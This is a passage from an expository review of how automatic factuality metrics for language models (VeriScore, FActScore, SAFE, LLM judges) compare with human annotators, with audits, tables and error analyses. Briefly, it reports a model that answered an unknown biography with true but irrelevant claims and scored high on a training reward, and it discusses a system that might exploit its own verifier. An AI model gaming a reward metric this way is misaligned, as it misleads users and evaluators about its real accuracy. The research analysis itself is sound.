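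The audits raise DeepFact-Eval's estimated accuracy on SciFact from 84.6% to 94.7%, but the higher figure deserves caution because it counts all 12 cases with poor evidence in the checker's favour and assumes that the checker was right in 40% of the other 17. When the experts could choose, they preferred the original label slightly more often than the checker's. The ExpertQA result is stronger because the experts worked blind, although they could use language models, which might make the same mistakes as the checker.

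### Asking a model to suggest errors

A model can also look for errors that people failed to record. Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, started with 1,650 news summaries that other researchers had annotated, including 500 labelled consistent with their source articles. The team removed summaries that were almost entirely made up and rewrote the existing explanations so that each described one error.

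They then asked GPT-4o to list every possible inconsistency. To make it search thoroughly, they told it in the prompt that the summary was inconsistent, even when the earlier annotators had found nothing wrong. The researchers reviewed the suggestions and discarded the false alarms. The number of recorded errors rose 31%, from 1,627 to 2,131, and 128 of the 500 "consistent" summaries turned out to contain errors. They removed another 181 summaries because they couldn't tell whether a suggestion was right. In one, the article said it was time for an astronaut to leave the space station, while the summary said he had left.

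The original annotators wrote their explanations to help people revise the summaries, which doesn't require a complete list of errors, so missing a quarter of them doesn't necessarily mean they were careless. But an incomplete list is a poor standard for testing an automatic metric.

Two people reviewed the suggestions for 150 summaries and agreed on 88% of them, with a kappa of 0.73. Both worked from the same list, so their agreement measures how consistently they filtered suggestions, but not how many errors were missing from the list.

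Peisakhovsky and colleagues later tested GPT-4o on the finished collection and examined 150 of the errors it missed. In 102 of them, the summary had added a true detail that wasn't in the article, such as the name of an asteroid that the article left unnamed. When annotators replaced such details with false ones, the model caught 88% of the false details. It seems to have missed the original additions because they were true, although the task was to judge whether the summary was faithful to the article. People who only review GPT-4o's suggestions will miss the same kind of error.

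### When annotators adopt a model's mistakes

Annotators may also accept bad suggestions. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) examined this risk among people judging factuality with an AI assistant's help, focusing on sentences where the model's confidence was 62% or lower. People who saw only search results, or a debate, did about as well as people without help, whether the assistant was right or wrong. They may have ignored the assistant. With every form of help, people sometimes failed to follow correct verdicts, so trusting an assistant too little can also be a problem.

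In Huang and colleagues' first round of objections, the expert was right and the checker wrong on 23 claims, and the expert gave in to the checker on four of them (17%). With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 39%. Crowdworkers who know less about the subject might give in more often.

Even so, the help was clearly worth having, since the experts' mistakes fell from 56 to 28. But the checker had also made a much larger share of these mistakes, 20 of the 28, compared with 16 of the original 56.

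This matters if researchers use the labels to test the same checker. The checker was right about 104 of the 143 known-answer claims, or 73%. The table gives the accuracy it would appear to have if it were scored against the experts' labels, with every label treated as either supported or unsupported.

| Standard | Checker's apparent accuracy |
|---|---|
| Experts' labels before they saw its objections | 56% |
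| Known answers | 73% |
| Experts' labels after they saw its objections | 81% |

The experts' original labels made the checker look much worse than it was. The labels it had helped to correct gave a higher and more accurate estimate of its performance, but they would also unfairly favor this checker over one that made different mistakes. Seo and colleagues avoided the most direct form of this problem by excluding from their ranking the four models that had flagged items.

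Huang and colleagues plan to update their labels mainly with automatic auditors and to bring experts back when more than 5% of the verdicts have changed. They will also keep monitoring accuracy on claims whose correct verdicts are already known. This safeguard is useful if those claims include errors that the auditors tend to miss, but it will no longer reveal the auditors' weaknesses if they can already detect every planted error.

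Rounds of objections and audits of disagreements both leave out the claims on which the annotator and the model agree. In Huang and colleagues' first round, the expert and the checker agreed on 80 claims with known answers, and both were wrong about 16. The proportion would probably be lower among ordinary claims, which contain fewer errors, but measuring it would require checking the labels on which they agree.

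## Where human judgements and automatic metrics disagree

Automatic factuality metrics follow much the same steps as human annotators. A metric can differ from the annotators at any step, so a disagreement over a label doesn't show which of them made a mistake, or whether either did.

### How VeriScore works

Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, designed a metric for long answers that mix facts with advice, opinions and examples. It has four steps:

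1. A language model reads the text one sentence at a time, along with up to three sentences before it and one after. It lists the claims that evidence could settle, replaces pronouns with names, and skips opinions, advice and fiction.
2. A program enters each claim into Google and keeps up to ten results. It uses only the title, link and snippet (the few lines of text that Google displays) and doesn't open the page.
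3. A language model compares the claim with these results. It labels the claim "supported" only if they support every part of it. Every other claim is "unsupported", whether the results contradict it or just don't settle it.
4. The program combines precision with a kind of recall in a score called F1@K.

If *T* is the number of claims in a response and *S* is the number supported, the formulas are:

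precision *P* = *S* ÷ *T*

recall *R* = *S* ÷ *K*, or 1 if *S* is larger than *K*

F1@K = 2 × *P* × *R* ÷ (*P* + *R*), or 0 if no claim is supported

*K* is the median number of claims per response, across all the tested models, for the same kind of prompt. In the biography of Ilse Varga, VeriScore should skip the opinion and extract the other nine claims. Suppose it correctly rejects the two false claims but also rejects the claim that she grew up in Szeged, because no snippet mentions it. Precision is then 6 ÷ 9, or 67%. If *K* is 12, recall is 6 ÷ 12, or 50%, and F1@K is 57%.

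This recall only counts supported claims. Unlike recall against a list of reference facts, it doesn't try to measure whether they are the ones a reader needed. It also depends on which other models are in the test. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, the same biographies from one model scored 0.44 with a *K* of 5 and 0.33 with a *K* of 29.

The rule in step 3 greatly affects what a low score means. Song and colleagues had three annotators label 320 claims using the search results. They found 176 supported and nine contradicted. The other 135 were inconclusive, nearly always because the results didn't address some part of the claim. VeriScore would label both the contradicted and the inconclusive claims "unsupported", although the evidence contradicted only nine of those 144 claims (6%).

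One inconclusive claim was that Japanese people encountered tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era. No search result mentioned both the period and the stuffed tigers, and the researchers searched extensively without finding anything for or against the claim. Such claims are common in explanations, where claims tend to be longer than in biographies. Claims from one set of explanations averaged 12 words, compared with seven for FActScore's biography claims, so they usually had more parts for the search results to support.

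### Three ways to compare a metric with people

The most direct way to compare a metric with human annotators is to check whether they give each claim the same label. Researchers can also use a collection of human-scored texts, such as LongSciVerify, to compare the metric's score for each text with the human score, usually by computing a correlation. They can also check whether the metric ranks systems in the same order as people do.

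A metric can do well on one of these comparisons and badly on another. Suppose two models each write 100 claims, and people find 80 of model X's and 72 of model Y's supported. Metric A marks a quarter of each model's supported claims as unsupported. Metric B marks eight of X's supported claims as unsupported and eight of Y's unsupported claims as supported.

| | Precision of X | Precision of Y | Claims with the same label as people |
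|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80% | 72% | |
| Metric A | 60% | 54% | 81% |
| Metric B | 72% | 80% | 92% |

Metric B agrees with human annotators on more claims than Metric A does, but it ranks the two models in the wrong order. Metric A's scores are far too low, but it ranks the models correctly because it underestimates both equally. Lage and Ostermann's rescored biographies similarly had much lower scores but kept the same order of models.

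A correlation between text scores also ignores a constant difference in strictness and, like any comparison of averages, can hide mistakes that cancel out.

Measured agreement between a metric and human judges can depend as much on which systems are compared as on the quality of the metric. Hwang and colleagues compared experts' preferences among long research reports with the scores from ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark in which a language model grades the reports. Kendall's tau was 0.25 for individual reports and 0.40 for the six systems that wrote them. Without one system, Elicit, the system-level tau rose to 0.70. Six systems form only 15 pairs, so one system that the experts and the benchmark rank differently can change tau a great deal.

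They also calculated how often the benchmark and the experts preferred the same report, using different sets of systems.

| Systems compared | Experts agreed with each other | Benchmark agreed with experts |
|---|---|---|
| All six | 55.0% | 51.6% |
| The experts' top two | 55.3% | 43.4% |
| The experts' top and bottom | 73.1% | 83.7% |

These figures are for overall quality, but the same problem would affect a test of a factuality metric. The benchmark used the same judge in every row, but the comparison in the last row was easier. A metric that can tell an excellent system from a poor one may still be unable to tell two good ones apart.

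### An audit of VeriScore's labels

*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* checks VeriScore claim by claim. Two of the researchers independently labelled 300 claims, 50 from each of six versions of a language model. Two hundred claims came from biographies and 100 from answers to other factual requests. The researchers tried to include equal numbers of claims that VeriScore had accepted and rejected, and took no more than one claim from any response.

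The annotators saw each claim in context, with up to ten search results, but not VeriScore's label. They could label the claim as supported, not supported or impossible to judge from the evidence. The analysis combined the last two labels, as VeriScore does. Both annotators agreed that 24 of the 300 items were not claims.

| Comparison | Claims | Agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore and the first annotator | 261 | 80% | 0.58 |
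| VeriScore and the second annotator | 289 | 75% | 0.49 |
| The two annotators | 261 | 78% | 0.50 |
| VeriScore and the annotators' consensus | 203 | 84% | 0.65 |

The last two rows cover different claims, so they don't show that VeriScore agrees with people better than people agree with each other. The consensus includes only the 203 claims that both annotators labelled the same way. It leaves out the 58 on which they disagreed, which were probably among the hardest.

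VeriScore matched both annotators on 171 of the 203 claims on which they agreed. On each of the 58 claims on which they disagreed, it matched exactly one of them, because there were only two possible labels. Averaged across the two annotators, its agreement rate was therefore (171 + 29) ÷ 261, or 77%, almost the same as the annotators' 78% agreement with each other.

Labels that annotators agree on are also more accurate than one person's labels. Suppose two annotators and a metric are each right about 90% of claims, and their mistakes are independent. The annotators will agree on 82% of claims, since they are both right about 81% and both wrong about 1%. Nearly all of their shared labels are correct, so the metric will match 89% of those labels. The metric's agreement with the shared labels is therefore higher than the annotators' agreement with each other, even though all three are equally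 accurate.

When researchers compare a metric with each annotator separately, the annotators can agree more with each other than with the metric. In *MUCH*, Dentan, Canesse and colleagues (2025) had two OpenAI models label claims in short answers, then kept only the answers in which the models agreed on every claim. Two people labelled 200 of these answers. Their kappa with each other was 0.92, but their kappas with the models' labels were only 0.82 and 0.85.

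Filtering also raised the annotators' measured agreement with each other, which had been a kappa of 0.80 in a random sample taken beforehand. The researchers attribute the rise to the removal of ambiguous answers. A metric's agreement with people can therefore be compared with agreement between people only if both figures cover the same claims.

Most of VeriScore's mistakes in the audit were claims it wrongly rejected. Where the annotators agreed with each other, they also agreed with 97% of VeriScore's acceptances but only 65% of its rejections. These percentages imply that it accepted about 122 of the 203 consensus claims and rejected about 81. Of its 32 mismatches with the consensus, about 28 were wrong rejections and about four were wrong acceptances.

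This could lower a model's score substantially. VeriScore found support for about 12 of the 28 claims (43%) in an average biography by the original model. If 97% of the accepted claims and 35% of the rejected ones were actually supported, the true figure would be about 62%. This estimate is rough because the audit combined different kinds of text and the error rates come from claims on which both annotators agreed.

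### Claims that are true but irrelevant

Human judgements and VeriScore can match on every claim in a text but differ on the text as a whole. When prompted for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, one model generated a statement that it had no information about him, followed by a description of what garden designers do. VeriScore counted statements such as "Garden designers consider the climate when designing gardens" as supported. The response scored 0.93 out of 1 on a training reward based on the share of supported claims, although it contained nothing about Suarez.

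Between 178 and 223 of the 490 biographies from each version of the model contained supported but irrelevant claims, except for one version that answered in a few words. The researchers filtered out irrelevant claims with a language model, which lowered precision by 4 to 7 points for biographies and 11 to 15 points for other answers.

The filter probably removed too many claims. In the audit, the annotators' consensus matched the filter's label for 99% of the claims it kept as relevant, but for only 55% of those it removed as irrelevant. The fall in precision due to irrelevant claims may therefore be only about half as large as the filtered scores indicate.

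Whether irrelevant claims cause a disagreement depends on what researchers ask annotators to judge. Annotators who judge whether each claim is supported will agree with VeriScore on the claims about garden designers and the climate, but annotators who rate the accuracy of the whole biography may give it a very low mark. Min and colleagues' annotators had a separate "irrelevant" label that counted against the score, so VeriScore's precision for the same text could be much higher than the precision calculated from their labels, even if neither set of judgements contained errors about the evidence.

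Measuring precision also requires a rule for responses that contain no claims. On the non-biography prompts, the version that answered in a few words had a precision of 10% when the researchers scored such responses as zero and 78% when they excluded them. People who saw only the responses with claims would have thought this version far more accurate than 10%.

### A judge that was too lenient

Hwang and colleagues found the opposite bias in the part of their benchmark that covers citations. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model checks whether excerpts from the cited sources fully support each claim in a report, so this part tests faithfulness to those sources rather than truth.

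In an initial comparison, experts chose which claims to check, so they often assessed different claims from the judge. Hwang and colleagues then recruited 15 researchers in AI and language processing to assess 80 claims that the judge had assessed. The researchers were to mark a claim "fully supported" only if the sources supported every aspect of it entirely. They could skip claims outside their expertise, but were discouraged from doing so because skipping might leave mostly simple claims.

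The judge and the researchers agreed on 69% of the claims, and on 75% of the decisions about whether an individual citation supported its claim. In 85% of the disagreements, the judge considered a claim fully supported but the researcher did not. If the researchers assessed each of the 80 claims once, that is about 21 of 25 disagreements.

The researchers often found the claims from Elicit's reports confusing. Excluding those reports raised agreement to 75% for claims and 81% for citations. Hwang and colleagues plausibly conclude that unclear claims caused much of the disagreement, but this doesn't show that the judge was right about those claims. Someone who can't tell what a claim means has good reason not to call it fully supported, and the judge may have guessed too readily. The increase also depends on only a few claims.

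This judge and VeriScore probably differ in large part because of the evidence they use. The judge reads excerpts selected by the system that wrote the report, so they are usually about the right subject and may share words with the claim. This makes it easy to overlook a detail that the excerpts don't support. VeriScore's snippets come from a search engine and may be cut off or irrelevant. In Song and colleagues' study, only 36% of the top search results and 13% of the tenth results supported or contradicted the claim. With such snippets, the easiest mistake is to miss support that is only implied or spread across several of them.

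The human annotators also followed different standards, and a stricter human standard makes an automatic judge look more lenient. Hwang and colleagues required full support for every aspect of a claim, whereas the instructions for the VeriScore audit also accepted claims that the evidence "clearly implies".

The mix of claims matters too, because a metric can be too strict only about claims that people accept, and too lenient only about claims that they reject. In the VeriScore audit, the annotators accepted about 146 of the 203 consensus claims, so VeriScore had more opportunities to be too strict than too lenient. But this doesn't explain the whole imbalance, because VeriScore wrongly rejected 19% of the claims the annotators accepted (28 of 146) and wrongly accepted only 7% of those they rejected (4 of 57). The 85% figure for Hwang and colleagues' judge can't be compared directly with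 these error rates, because it gives only the direction of the judge's discrepancies.

Automatic metrics can be either stricter or more lenient than people. In Huang and colleagues' comparison of checkers, those that read short extracts often rejected true claims, while GPT-Researcher accepted many unsupported ones.

### When the metric may be right

Disagreement with people counts against a metric only if the people are right. Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, had people and models choose the better of two answers, one of which contained planted errors. They had GPT-4o mini write two answers to each of 100 prompts, then changed one to three facts, such as names, dates or numbers, in one answer and corrected any obvious errors in the other.

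Some of the automatic judges had a fact-checking tool adapted from SAFE, which checks each claim with web searches.

| Who judged | Chose the answer without planted errors |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o with simple instructions | 63% |
| The same, with the fact-checking tool | 81% |
| GPT-4o with detailed instructions | 78% |
| The same, with the fact-checking tool | 80% |
| Three human annotators, on average | 77% |

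The human accuracy figure excludes the 18% of judgements in which annotators chose a tie. If a tie counts as half right, their accuracy falls to about 72%. The judges with the tool scored higher, but with a sample of 100 pairs, their scores have a margin of error of about eight points.

Detailed instructions, which told GPT-4o to write its own answer first for comparison, raised its accuracy by 15 points over simple instructions that asked only for the better answer. Adding the tool to the detailed instructions raised accuracy by only two more points. When Findeis and colleagues gave GPT-4o web search and a program for running code, but no set procedure for using them, its accuracy did not improve noticeably.

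The annotators weren't experts, and choosing between two similar answers is different from estimating what share of a text's claims are true. A judge could be good at spotting the altered answer but still too strict or too lenient when it labels claims one by one. Even so, the test is good evidence that when a metric disagrees with non-expert annotators, the metric isn't always wrong.

OpenAI's staff reached a similar conclusion about the factuality grader in the GPT-5 system card when they inspected its disagreements with people. The grader's 75% agreement rate is less informative on its own, because a program that accepted every claim would be right more often than that if 90% of the claims were true.

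But reviewers may favour the grader if they know which verdict it gave. A stronger check would hide whether each verdict came from the grader or a human, and would include some claims on which the grader and the human annotators agreed.

Comparing a metric's labels with people's labels can also show whether a system exploits the metric. Chen and colleagues' system checks its own sentences with VeriScore's claim extractor and verifier as it writes, so it could get a higher VeriScore by keeping false sentences that VeriScore tends to accept. The researchers compared VeriScore's labels with people's labels for sentences from this system and from an ordinary system that retrieves documents before writing. Agreement (kappa) was 0.65 for the new system and 0.61 for the ordinary one, so there was no sign that VeriScore was less reliable on the new system's sentences.

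The test had only 95 usable labels for the two systems together, too few to rule out a moderate decline. The 95% interval around each kappa would extend roughly 0.2 in either direction. The sentences were also chosen so that those with different numbers of unsupported claims were equally common. Kappa would probably be lower for an ordinary sample, in which most sentences might have no unsupported claims.

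### Finding the cause of a disagreement

Annotators and metrics can disagree because they used different evidence. This is one of the easiest causes to miss, because the metric can appear to have misread evidence it was never given. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared three metrics with the majority verdicts of three annotators, who checked 786 claims from 18 biographies with full access to the internet.

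| Metric | Where it looked for evidence | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore | One Wikipedia page | 70% |
| SAFE | Google, with five searches per claim | 84% |
| BAFE, the researchers' own metric | One Wikipedia page, then one Google search if the page didn't support the claim | 89% |

FActScore rejected the true claim that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate* because it checked the claim only against the Wikipedia page of Lanny Flaherty, the subject of the biography. The film's page supports the claim. This restriction also helps explain why VeriScore's precision fell by about 20 points when researchers replaced web results with the subject's Wikipedia article.

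More searching didn't always help. Zhao and colleagues found that SAFE's five searches often returned the same results, and that its snippets could be misleading. For example, SAFE rejected the true claim that the film *City of God* received four Academy Award nominations, after repeatedly finding a snippet that listed 50 nominations from all awards. Unlike FActScore's mistake, this error came partly from misreading the snippet.

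The table gives an example of each main cause and a way to test for it.

| Cause | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Claim extraction | VeriScore extracted bare song titles from a list of Mindy Smith's singles and labelled them supported | Show people the claim beside the original sentence |
| Different evidence | Hackford's film was on a page that FActScore didn't use | Give the metric the annotator's evidence, and the annotator the metric's |
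| Different rules for missing evidence | VeriScore treats the claim about stuffed tigers as unsupported, but an annotator might choose "unable to decide" | Record "contradicted" and "not settled" separately, then combine them in the same way |
| Human error | An annotator overlooked evidence in a table that Jack Leach bats left-handed | Include claims with known answers, and have someone else recheck the evidence |
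| Metric error | SAFE took the film's total nominations for its Academy Award nominations | Have people recheck the same evidence without seeing either verdict |

The order of these tests matters. If an extracted claim is only that Hackford directed "the film", an annotator who can see the whole biography will know which film it means, but a metric given only the claim can't identify it. Comparing their judgements of the evidence is useful only after the claim has been corrected. Likewise, a third person can't decide which judgement of the evidence is wrong if the annotator and the metric were given different pages.

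The VeriScore audit had removed most of the earlier causes of disagreement, because the annotators saw each claim with its original sentence, judged it against search results and followed the same rule for missing evidence. VeriScore was therefore probably wrong to reject the 28 claims that both annotators accepted. A few of these disagreements might instead come from how readily the annotators treated a fact as implied, which a third reader could check.

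Dentan and colleagues removed a neutral label, which they had identified as the main cause of disagreement between annotators. This made the labels easier to compare, but annotators had to call every claim correct or incorrect, even if they had found no good evidence either way. Many of the remaining disagreements between annotators and the models concerned facts missing from the Wikipedia page supplied for the question. Annotators could consult other Wikipedia pages, while the models saw only three short passages from the supplied page.

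Some disagreements don't result from mistakes. Zhao and colleagues reviewed 50 claims on which their annotators had disagreed and attributed only 24% to annotation errors. Most of the others involved ambiguous claims or different standards. For example, annotators disagreed about whether Ramesses III had "established the stability of Egypt" by defending it against external threats. No metric can match both answers, so a study should report such claims separately instead of counting them all as metric errors.

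Researchers need to save the list of claims that the metric scored. Two runs of VeriScore on the same responses produced identical lists for fewer than half of them. If people label the claims from one run and the metric scores those from another, part of the difference between their scores will come from differences between the lists.

Researchers should count the causes of disagreement separately for each system, because a metric that is equally strict with every system may still rank them correctly. The VeriScore audit is too small for this. For each version, it has an average of only about 14 rejected claims on which the annotators agreed, so the margin of error for each version's share of wrong rejections would be about 25 percentage points. The audit is good evidence that VeriScore is too strict overall, but it can't show whether VeriScore is stricter with some versions than with others.
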